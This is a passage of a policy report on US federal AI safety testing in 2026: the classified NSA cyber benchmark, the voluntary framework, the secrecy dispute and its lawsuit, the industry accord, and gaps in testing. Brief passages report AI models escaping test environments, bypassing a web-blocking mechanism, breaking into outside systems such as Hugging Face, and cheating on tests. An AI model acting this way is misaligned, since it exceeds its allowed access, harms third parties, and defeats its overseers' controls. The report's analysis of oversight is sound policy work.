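2. They set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director (who leads the White House office on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others from the Department of War.
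3. They share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate."
4. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
5. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners."
6. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

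The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and hospitals on September 1 and to everyone else on October 1. The government could have the model from August 2, which is 60 days before the public gets it.

The order does not make clear whether the NSA's director only chooses the threshold or also decides whether each model meets it. The NSA will probably do both, because anyone who applies a secret threshold has to know what it is. The order also does not specify who decides when sharing an assessment is "appropriate."

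NIST has a small role. The three departments must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, as they design the system, but the NSA's director does not have to consult NIST about the threshold. The order does not mention the Center.

Biden's order had also singled out the most dangerous models, but it defined them more broadly and published the definition.

| Subject | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
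|---|---|---|
| Dangers that define the models | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, evasion of human control | Cyber capability |
| Threshold | Public; 10²⁶ training operations until Commerce set a better one | Classified |
| Developers' part | Compulsory reports on training, security and test results | Voluntary access for the government |
| Lead agency | Commerce | Treasury, the NSA and CISA |
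| Power to block a release | None | None |

The new threshold is an improvement in one respect, because a test of what a model can do is a better guide to danger than the amount of computing used to train it. But it would not cover a model that was very good at virology and poor at hacking, or one whose only danger was that it was hard to control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, toward AI security, which means protecting them from threats like cyberattack. It also warns that the testing could miss dangerous models if large developers do not take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short.

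Federal policy still requires some AI systems to be controllable. On June 5, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security, which the Congressional Research Service also describes. It requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable, robust, "steerable, and controllable." This protects soldiers and intelligence officers from models that are unreliable or hard to control. The June order has no equivalent test for the models that companies sell to everyone else.

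### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the Center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

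The instruction came as concern grew that criminals or hostile states could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work the Center was already doing. The Center was expected to continue testing internally and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda. The week before, OpenAI had called for a stronger Center.

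The biological part of this explanation fits poorly with the order, since the new classified process covers only cyber capability. The Center could still test for biological risks, but the public would not see the results.

In July the Center still published its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. By November it had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The Associated Press also reported that some of the Center's staff were answering informally to the White House.

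The Center had published no evaluation of an American model in the year before June, so the public lost less information about American models than the news suggested, and officials did not need a new instruction to keep the Center's findings on Mythos secret. The halt put at risk the work the Center did publish, which was mostly on testing methods. Concern about hackers is a weak reason to withhold a paper on how to catch models cheating on tests, because it helps every tester and is of little use to attackers.

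In a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued for publishing on national security grounds (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He wrote that the Center's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and that open findings help companies and outside researchers build better tests. Budd welcomed the NSA's expertise and wanted the two agencies to work together. He asked the White House to let the Center publish "to the extent possible," which would allow it to withhold dangerous details.

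### The export directive against Anthropic

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department showed that the government could stop a release without a licensing law. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two are versions of one model. Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only days before, has stronger safeguards for general use.

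The directive banned foreigners from using the models, but Americans lost access too. PBS News reported that Anthropic disabled the models, citing what the company called unspecified national security concerns. It probably did so for everyone because a company that sells access over the internet cannot easily check each user's nationality. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, writes that the government effectively took both models off the market and then worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security before they returned. The models were unavailable until the end of the month.

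The bureau apparently acted because another company had warned it of a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws, according to the Brennan Center. If so, the problem was a weak safeguard, similar to those the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had helped Anthropic fix before. The new benchmark measures cyber capability, so it would not test whether a jailbreak could unlock that capability.

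The best argument for the bureau's action is that it was fast. If a jailbreak lets anyone use a model that can break into hospitals and payment networks, waiting weeks for a formal review could allow serious harm. But the government did not publish its evidence, so nobody outside the government could judge whether the loophole was serious enough to justify disabling the models for every customer.

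The directive also makes the order's promise about licensing less reassuring. Section 3 says that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models, but this limits only what officials can do under that section. They kept their export control powers, and every developer had now seen them use those powers.

### The voluntary framework

Companies were showing models to the government before the framework existed. Forlini reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before its July 9 release of GPT-5.6, and that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it.

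On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 officials went through the text with a group of companies that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios later reported that the officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so companies that agreed to follow the framework had to work from memory.

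What the public knows comes from people who were briefed. Their accounts, mostly in Axios, include these terms:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk."
- It leaves out open models, which anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.
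- During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed records of who uses them.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.

The government also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This makes the results more relevant to what customers will get, but leaves less time to fix problems that require retraining the model.

The accounts also mention limits on employees' access during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes these to be the developer's own employees. If so, the framework restricts a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which few earlier proposals did. That would address a real safety risk, because in July OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while one of OpenAI's unreleased models was still being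 tested.

Excluding open models leaves a large gap in a national security testing system, because it omits the Chinese models that worry Washington most. However, their developers would be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review anyway. Officials told companies that they might add open models later, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). The NSA reportedly wants access to all models, but neither the order nor the reported framework requires developers to take part.

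Some smaller companies that work with open models fear instead that customers will prefer closed products with the government's apparent approval, Nolan reports. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that companies that were not at the briefing may also stay out because they know too little about the terms. Their absence would weaken the program, which the secrecy was meant to protect.

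The definition had not become much clearer by September. One person told Axios that the government was in effect relying on companies to know when they were building a new frontier model. The final text also had no process for companies to report publicly on harm caused by unreleased models, such as the harm at Hugging Face.

#### Whether it is voluntary

Critics on the left and right agree that the framework works like a license. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it "voluntary" in name only. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was heading for a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

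Those who call the framework licensing are right about the pressure on companies. A developer that releases a model against the government's wishes risks losing federal business or receiving an export directive like Anthropic's. But "licensing" overstates the government's formal power, because a company can wait out the 30 days and release its model without approval, whereas a licensing agency can refuse permission to sell a product. Companies under this framework also have less protection than license applicants, who can usually read the rules and appeal a refusal.

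### The lawsuit over the framework

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that the June order did not require officials to publish the framework. The order classified only the benchmarking process and the threshold, not the framework itself. Asked about this in August, a White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone." CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished.

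The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit legal group, had asked for it on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. The group sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) names the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Treasury. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the group also asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order to act before the case is decided.

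Two weeks later the group narrowed its request to four kinds of records, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026):

- the text of the framework
- the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order also created
- the documents that identify the "trusted partners"
- the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

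On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would not release any of them, even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as a refusal despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. The refusal may not have broken that agreement, because a deal on what officials will search for does not necessarily commit them to release what they find.

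The government had to list what it was withholding. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated July 31, and the government claimed three exemptions for it. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret, and Exemption 5 covers privileged internal documents, such as advice and drafts.

The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. The framework may quote parts of the secret threshold, or the White House may have classified the framework later. Either could justify blacking out some passages, but it is harder to see why all seven pages would need protection after officials had shown them to a room full of company employees.

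Exemption 5 also looks like a weak reason to withhold a finished policy, because it is mainly meant to let officials debate freely before they decide. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a separate request and told the Daily Signal that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records." The exemption applies much better to another document on the list, a draft executive order on AI security dated May 24, three days after Trump called off the first signing.

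### Reasons to keep the tests secret

Officials have publicly defended the secrecy only in very general terms, citing national security and a framework that is still changing. There are better arguments for keeping at least the tests themselves secret.

Cyber tests on current models turn up unknown flaws in real software, as the Center's test of Opus 4.6 did. Publishing such a result before the software's maintainers fix the flaw gives attackers a target. OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same problem on a larger scale in December 2026, when they announced in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

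The NSA can also build tests that a civilian agency can't. It knows how state-backed attackers work because it tracks them and breaks into foreign networks itself. It could turn that knowledge into realistic tests, but only if the tests stay secret.

Secrecy also keeps test questions out of the data that developers train on, as the Center's private benchmarks already did. Running a secret question on a company's computers may reveal it to the company, which is a reason to test in a government facility.

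A secret threshold is harder to game, because a developer that knew the exact threshold could hold a model just below it or submit an early version that scored lower. Foreign spies could also use a public list of models above the threshold to identify the ones most worth stealing.

### What outsiders cannot check

Each of these arguments is for keeping something specific secret, such as a test question, an unfixed flaw or a passing score. None of them is a good reason to hide who carries out the review, how a company can challenge a result or who the trusted partners are. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favors light regulation, told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works."

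Mistakes in secret results are also more likely to go uncorrected. Any reader of the 2024 report on o1 could see that it gave two scores for one hacking test. A similar error in a classified report could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold, and the developer might never learn why.

The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, objects that one agency both sets the standard and applies it. If the NSA sets the threshold too high, dangerous models will escape review, and the people best placed to notice will be those who set it. The order provides some protection, since three departments develop the tests and the NSA's director must consult other officials. But all of them work for the same president, and most are responsible for security. Having NIST check the measurements would add a reviewer with no stake in the threshold.

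The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It defends American networks but also spies on foreign ones, and an unknown software flaw is useful for spying as long as nobody fixes it. When a model under test finds such a flaw, the agency may have less interest than the public in a quick repair. The Center's practice was to report flaws to the software's maintainers. The order tells the new clearinghouse to coordinate repairs, but the clearinghouse's rules are among the records that the government refused to release.

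Members of Congress have raised the same concern about accountability. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told Nolan that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned," and has co-sponsored a bill to put it there. Other lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc," according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). In December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the agency's role to "a secret regulatory regime."

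The earlier agreements that gave NIST access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did not provide for public transparency either, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the 2024 reports were voluntary.

The June order lets officials share assessments with researchers, so they could be more open than they have been. The UK institute's 2024 test of Claude is also a precedent for publishing partial results, since the institute withheld only the biology findings.

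## The voluntary pledge, the new name and White House supervision, September to December 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the Center test its models, did not sign. The accord covers more safety questions than the NSA's classified tests do, but it leaves the companies to answer those questions themselves.

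### What the companies agreed to

The accord fills two pages, one of them for signatures. It recommends four layers of controls for any company that trains and deploys frontier models, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026):

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends) during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
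2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text adds that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

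The mention of alignment is a significant addition. The June order deals only with a model's cyber capabilities, and in 2025 the Commerce Department had directed the search for covert, malicious behavior mainly at foreign systems. Now the White House was endorsing checks on whether American models do what their makers want. It had recent reasons to do so, since Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

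The companies already followed several of the recommended practices, as Deutscher noted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026), but the practices had not always worked. In August, OpenAI disclosed that the model behind the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The board committee may be the most useful part of the accord, because an internal safety team can do little if executives ignore it, and directors can overrule a chief executive.

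### Whether anyone checks

The administration has not said how it will monitor whether the companies comply, ABC News reported in November. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. When a reporter asked about guardrails, he mentioned the Justice Department and the FBI as agencies that could deal with wrongdoing, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). But those agencies investigate crimes, and it is not a crime for a company to skip a voluntary audit.

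That leaves the outside auditor as the main check. According to Mascellino, the auditor reports to the board committee. A listed company's financial auditor also reports to the board, but it has to publish an opinion and follow common standards, and a regulator inspects its work. AI auditors have no such regulator, and the signatories plan to develop the standards for their own audits. They can draw on a framework for AI safety audits that a startup called AIUC published in 2025 with input from several AI companies.

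The Biden administration's voluntary pledge gave the government a larger role. ABC News reports that leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the Commerce Department's new testing body and to follow federal guidelines on tests and transparency reports.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to enforce parts of the new accord indirectly. It acts against companies that deceive their customers, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deception. A company that advertised outside audits but never held them would risk similar action. Breaches of the accord's more general terms, such as the promise of robust internal controls, would be harder to prove.

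Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start." David Sacks, by then again described as a Trump AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president. Amodei's description fits the text better, since the accord leaves room for later laws. But the administration was not promising those laws soon. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

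### "Super intelligence" and the Center's second renaming

Trump signed an executive order the same day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," or SI, in federal usage. Agencies must use the new term in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old term. The order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI, so it does not change what any agency may test. It gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until November 28, to draft a new definition for Congress.

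Trump argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Before signing, he had asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super." In a YouGov poll that week, however, 53 percent of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 percent preferred "super intelligence." In *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, Lawler (2026) connects the name change to worry in Washington and Silicon Valley about public opposition to AI and data centers. Some company representatives told Lawler they would use "SI" with the president and federal agencies, while others did not expect the term to spread further.

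The new term will cause some confusion in safety research. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. The legal definition of AI covers much simpler software, including programs that only make predictions or recommendations. A federal report on the risks of super intelligence could now be about either a system that escapes human control or a program that sorts job applications.

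The Center changed its name again that autumn, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) called it "recently renamed" on October 28. The June 2025 renaming came with a new list of tasks, but this one apparently did not and probably just followed from the order on terminology.

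### The Super Intelligence Force

After the signing, Trump told reporters that the White House was considering a ten-person AI safety committee and that he would soon name an "AI czar," Deutscher reported. On October 4 he announced a smaller group, the Super Intelligence Force. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the FTC chairman head it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the other members.

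The group has 120 days, or until early February 2027 if counted from the announcement, to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and how the government should respond. Its subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards, and how AI companies report breaches and hacks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The work on reporting could fill a gap in the June framework, which had no process for companies to report publicly on harm caused by unreleased models. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reported that Trump described the aim differently, as making sure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI.

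Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes the group's job as coordinating federal work on AI. Its practical power comes from its members' offices. Clayton's office coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and Bessent's department helps run the classified benchmarking. None of the four members is from NIST or the Commerce Department, so the civilian testers are not represented in the group that will recommend standards.

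The FTC chairman is the member who could do the most for public safety. The commission protects consumers from fraud and deception, which are among the harms that federal AI testing has mostly left out, and it does not need a national security reason to ask whether a chatbot misleads its customers. Trump also said the group would hear from consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The White House had consulted a narrower range of outsiders on the June framework. The group would still need someone to test models for the harms that consumer groups describe.

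### Informal reports to the White House

On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the Center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried, does not identify the office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the continuing conversations and asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the Center.

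The accounts of two unnamed former officials are reasonable evidence that someone made the request, but much weaker evidence of what has happened since. ABC News did not report that anyone had altered a finding.

Some critics fear that White House officials will politicize decisions on subjects from cybersecurity to biological weapons, or soften findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in these jobs. The administration would find it awkward to publish a damaging report on a company it had just asked to regulate itself.

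Political pressure could also make findings harsher. The administration had spent much of 2026 in conflict with Anthropic, and an official who wanted to punish a company could press for a severe reading of an ambiguous test. Outsiders would have trouble noticing pressure in either direction, because the Center had stopped publishing and an informal arrangement may leave no record of who asked for a change. If the White House put the arrangement in writing, the Center's staff would at least know whose instructions they had to follow.

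Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president might give the Center more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument has some weight because independence had not protected the Center. It had lost two directors in four months, the June order did not mention it, and its budget was still $10 million a year. An office that the president's staff talk to every week is harder to leave out of the next order. More money is less certain, since Congress sets the budget and the administration had requested an increase before these reports began.

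In August, members of Congress began asking why the Center had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing. The White House told the Associated Press in November that Trump had commissioned the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to write a report on AI risks. The council could look at the whole range of dangers, including those that security agencies do not test for. But it cannot replace a testing office, and its report will depend on the results that the agencies and companies choose to share.

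### What civilian testing still produces

Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST opened its AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026. The program grades models' performance in selected areas using data reserved for the tests, which fits NIST's traditional role of measuring how well a technology works. Good scores help buyers but do not establish that a product is safe.

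The Center's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, produced DualChem, a benchmark closer to a safety test, which Scale published on October 28. It was the first benchmark from a research agreement announced in February 2025. Scale asked the government which national security subject to start with, and the government chose chemistry. None of the Center's own publications up to May 2026 had focused on chemical weapons, so the benchmark fills a gap within the narrower mandate.

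DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and the procedures for making them. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. While earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, DualChem uses realistic questions with both good and bad uses. These are harder for a model because the wording does not show what the user wants. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of a question about synthesizing a protein, where the same process could make a useful material or a dangerous one.

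Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered around 50 percent of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. The models often assessed the severity of a question's dual-use risk differently than experts did. Even when a model identified a question as possibly dual-use, it usually answered.

A model that refused every dual-use question would be useless to ordinary chemists, so answering is not always a mistake. It is more worrying that the models' judgments about danger seem to have had little influence on which questions they answered. Researchers would expect a model to refuse more often when the risk is high and the benefit low, and to answer more often when the reverse is true, but Sehwag said they did not find this pattern.

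Scale presents DualChem as a way to study uplift, but a model's accuracy is only part of uplift. Suppose a novice needs five correct answers in a row to make a compound. If each answer is independent, a model that is right 67 percent of the time would get all five right about 13.5 percent of the time, and a model that is right 50 percent of the time would do so about 3 percent of the time. In practice the novice could improve those odds by asking again or looking things up, but might also fail in the laboratory even with perfect instructions. A laboratory trial could measure both effects.

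The public learned of these results from Scale, just as it had learned of the Center's tests of American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Private partners can make some findings public while the Center publishes nothing, but they also have services to sell. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could "easily" build similar tests in any field the government cares about. If he is right, Scale could build a comparable benchmark for fraud or for deception by a model, but the government would have to ask for it.

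### The cryptography disclosure

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they had told the US government before the public. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

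Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). The Record also reported that, after a US briefing, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. The British agency saw no immediate threat either.

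The disclosure is good evidence that a confidential channel between AI companies and the government can work. The companies took a serious finding to the government before telling the public, and they withheld the methods an attacker would need. The British confirmation also suggests that a second government could help check a secret result by publicly vouching for it. However, the Americans had briefed Britain, which may not have checked everything itself.

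The companies named no algorithms, which also made it hard for outsiders to judge how much was at risk. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (2026) says Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and cites a Financial Times report that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). In their joint statement, the companies announced no pause but wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks. It is unclear whether they refused the request or agreed to part of it. The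 NSA had a good defensive reason to ask, but as a spy agency it could also gain from keeping such research within a small group. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

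The case is weak evidence about the government's tests. The companies found the weaknesses themselves, and nothing public indicates that the NSA's benchmark would have caught them. The case also barely tested the companies' willingness to report, because the flaws were in other people's cryptography and finding them showed how capable the models were. A company has much more to lose by reporting that its new model deceives its operators, especially if the report might delay a release. If a company reported that its model gave customers dangerous medical advice or treated job applicants unfairly, the NSA would have no obvious reason to act.

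## Which safety questions federal testing leaves out

As of December 2026, the federal government has published no test of a general-purpose American model for discrimination, effects on children or power to persuade. Several agencies have authority over these harms, but investigating a company after a complaint is different from testing its model. The table compares the main questions. Much of the testing is classified, so the government may have examined some questions marked "none published".

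| Question | Federal testing | Others who have published findings |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices; none published on general-purpose models | Journalists, academics |
| Children's use, emotional reliance | None published; the FTC has asked companies for their own records | AI companies |
| Persuasion | Only whether models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives | Universities, the UK institute |
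| Deception, unsanctioned action | The Center's 2025 study of cheating on tests | AI companies, METR, the UK institute |
| Evaluation awareness, loss of control | None published | AI companies, the UK institute |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The Center, but not the NSA's benchmark | AI companies, Scale AI, the UK institute |
| Cyberattack | The NSA and the Center | AI companies, the UK institute |

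The Energy and Defense Departments do little to fill these gaps. The Energy Department works on weapons and infrastructure, and Trump's June 2026 memorandum on controllable AI covers only the systems that national security agencies adopt.

### Discrimination

Medicine has the strongest federal check on faulty AI products, because a company generally needs the FDA's authorization to sell a medical device. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) counts more than 1,250 authorized devices that use AI as of early 2025, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The FDA reviews evidence before sale, collects reports of harm afterward and can order a recall. None of those devices used generative AI, so the agency's experience was with programs that read scans, not with chatbots. A general chatbot can still give medical advice without this review if its developer doesn't sell it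 as a medical product.

According to Rost, no national body monitors the statistical programs that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, and there is no standard way to report their errors across states. Some state courts use one called COMPAS, whose developer treats its method as a trade secret. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, found that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as others to be falsely labeled high-risk. Academics found the program only marginally more accurate than untrained volunteers.

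COMPAS is far simpler than a language model, and its errors were not hard to measure once someone had the records. But the public learned about them because a newsroom chose to examine that product. A federal tester could run the same check on every tool that courts or employers buy, and repeat it after each update. NIST has the skills to do this.

### Children and emotional reliance

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. Such an order gives the commission the companies' own records, which can show that a company never ran a test but not what that test would have found.

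Emotional reliance on chatbots can affect many people even if it is rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI chose the definition and built the software that applied it, so the figure cannot be compared with a rival's. A government tester could apply the same definition to every company's chatbot.

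Part of such a test could be done quickly. Testers could write conversations in the voice of a lonely fourteen-year-old and record whether the model encourages the child to talk to a parent or to keep talking to the model. Effects on real people take longer to measure. They may build up over months, so a 30-day review could miss them even if testers looked for them. A method from persuasion research might help measure them.

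### Persuasion

Two research teams published large experiments on AI persuasion in 2026, and their results look contradictory at first. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. Several team members work at the UK institute.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives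 each group's effect relative to the control group, in points on the rating scale.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

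Coaching narrowed the gap only slightly, even though the coached debaters had practiced against the AI that beat them and had seen what it would have written at key moments in their own conversations. The gap disappeared when the team slowed the AI to human speed and limited its messages to human length. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when slowed down.

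The more claims a partner made, the more participants changed their views, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing when a partner was making things up. This is the most worrying result in the study because it means accuracy depends on whoever trains and instructs the model.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

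When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations.

People in these experiments had agreed to sit through a political argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who hadn't. The researchers built a chatbot service, had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks, then randomly assigned them to three groups for another eight weeks. They secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these had a single openly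 persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which would equal about 1 percentage point of the vote if the policy had been on a ballot. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points of the vote.

The covert effort failed partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in the group never saw it mention the topic, even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to the service. Those who did see a mention still changed their views much less than people in the open conversation. A typical covert mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open chat. Users in the covert group also rated the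 chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

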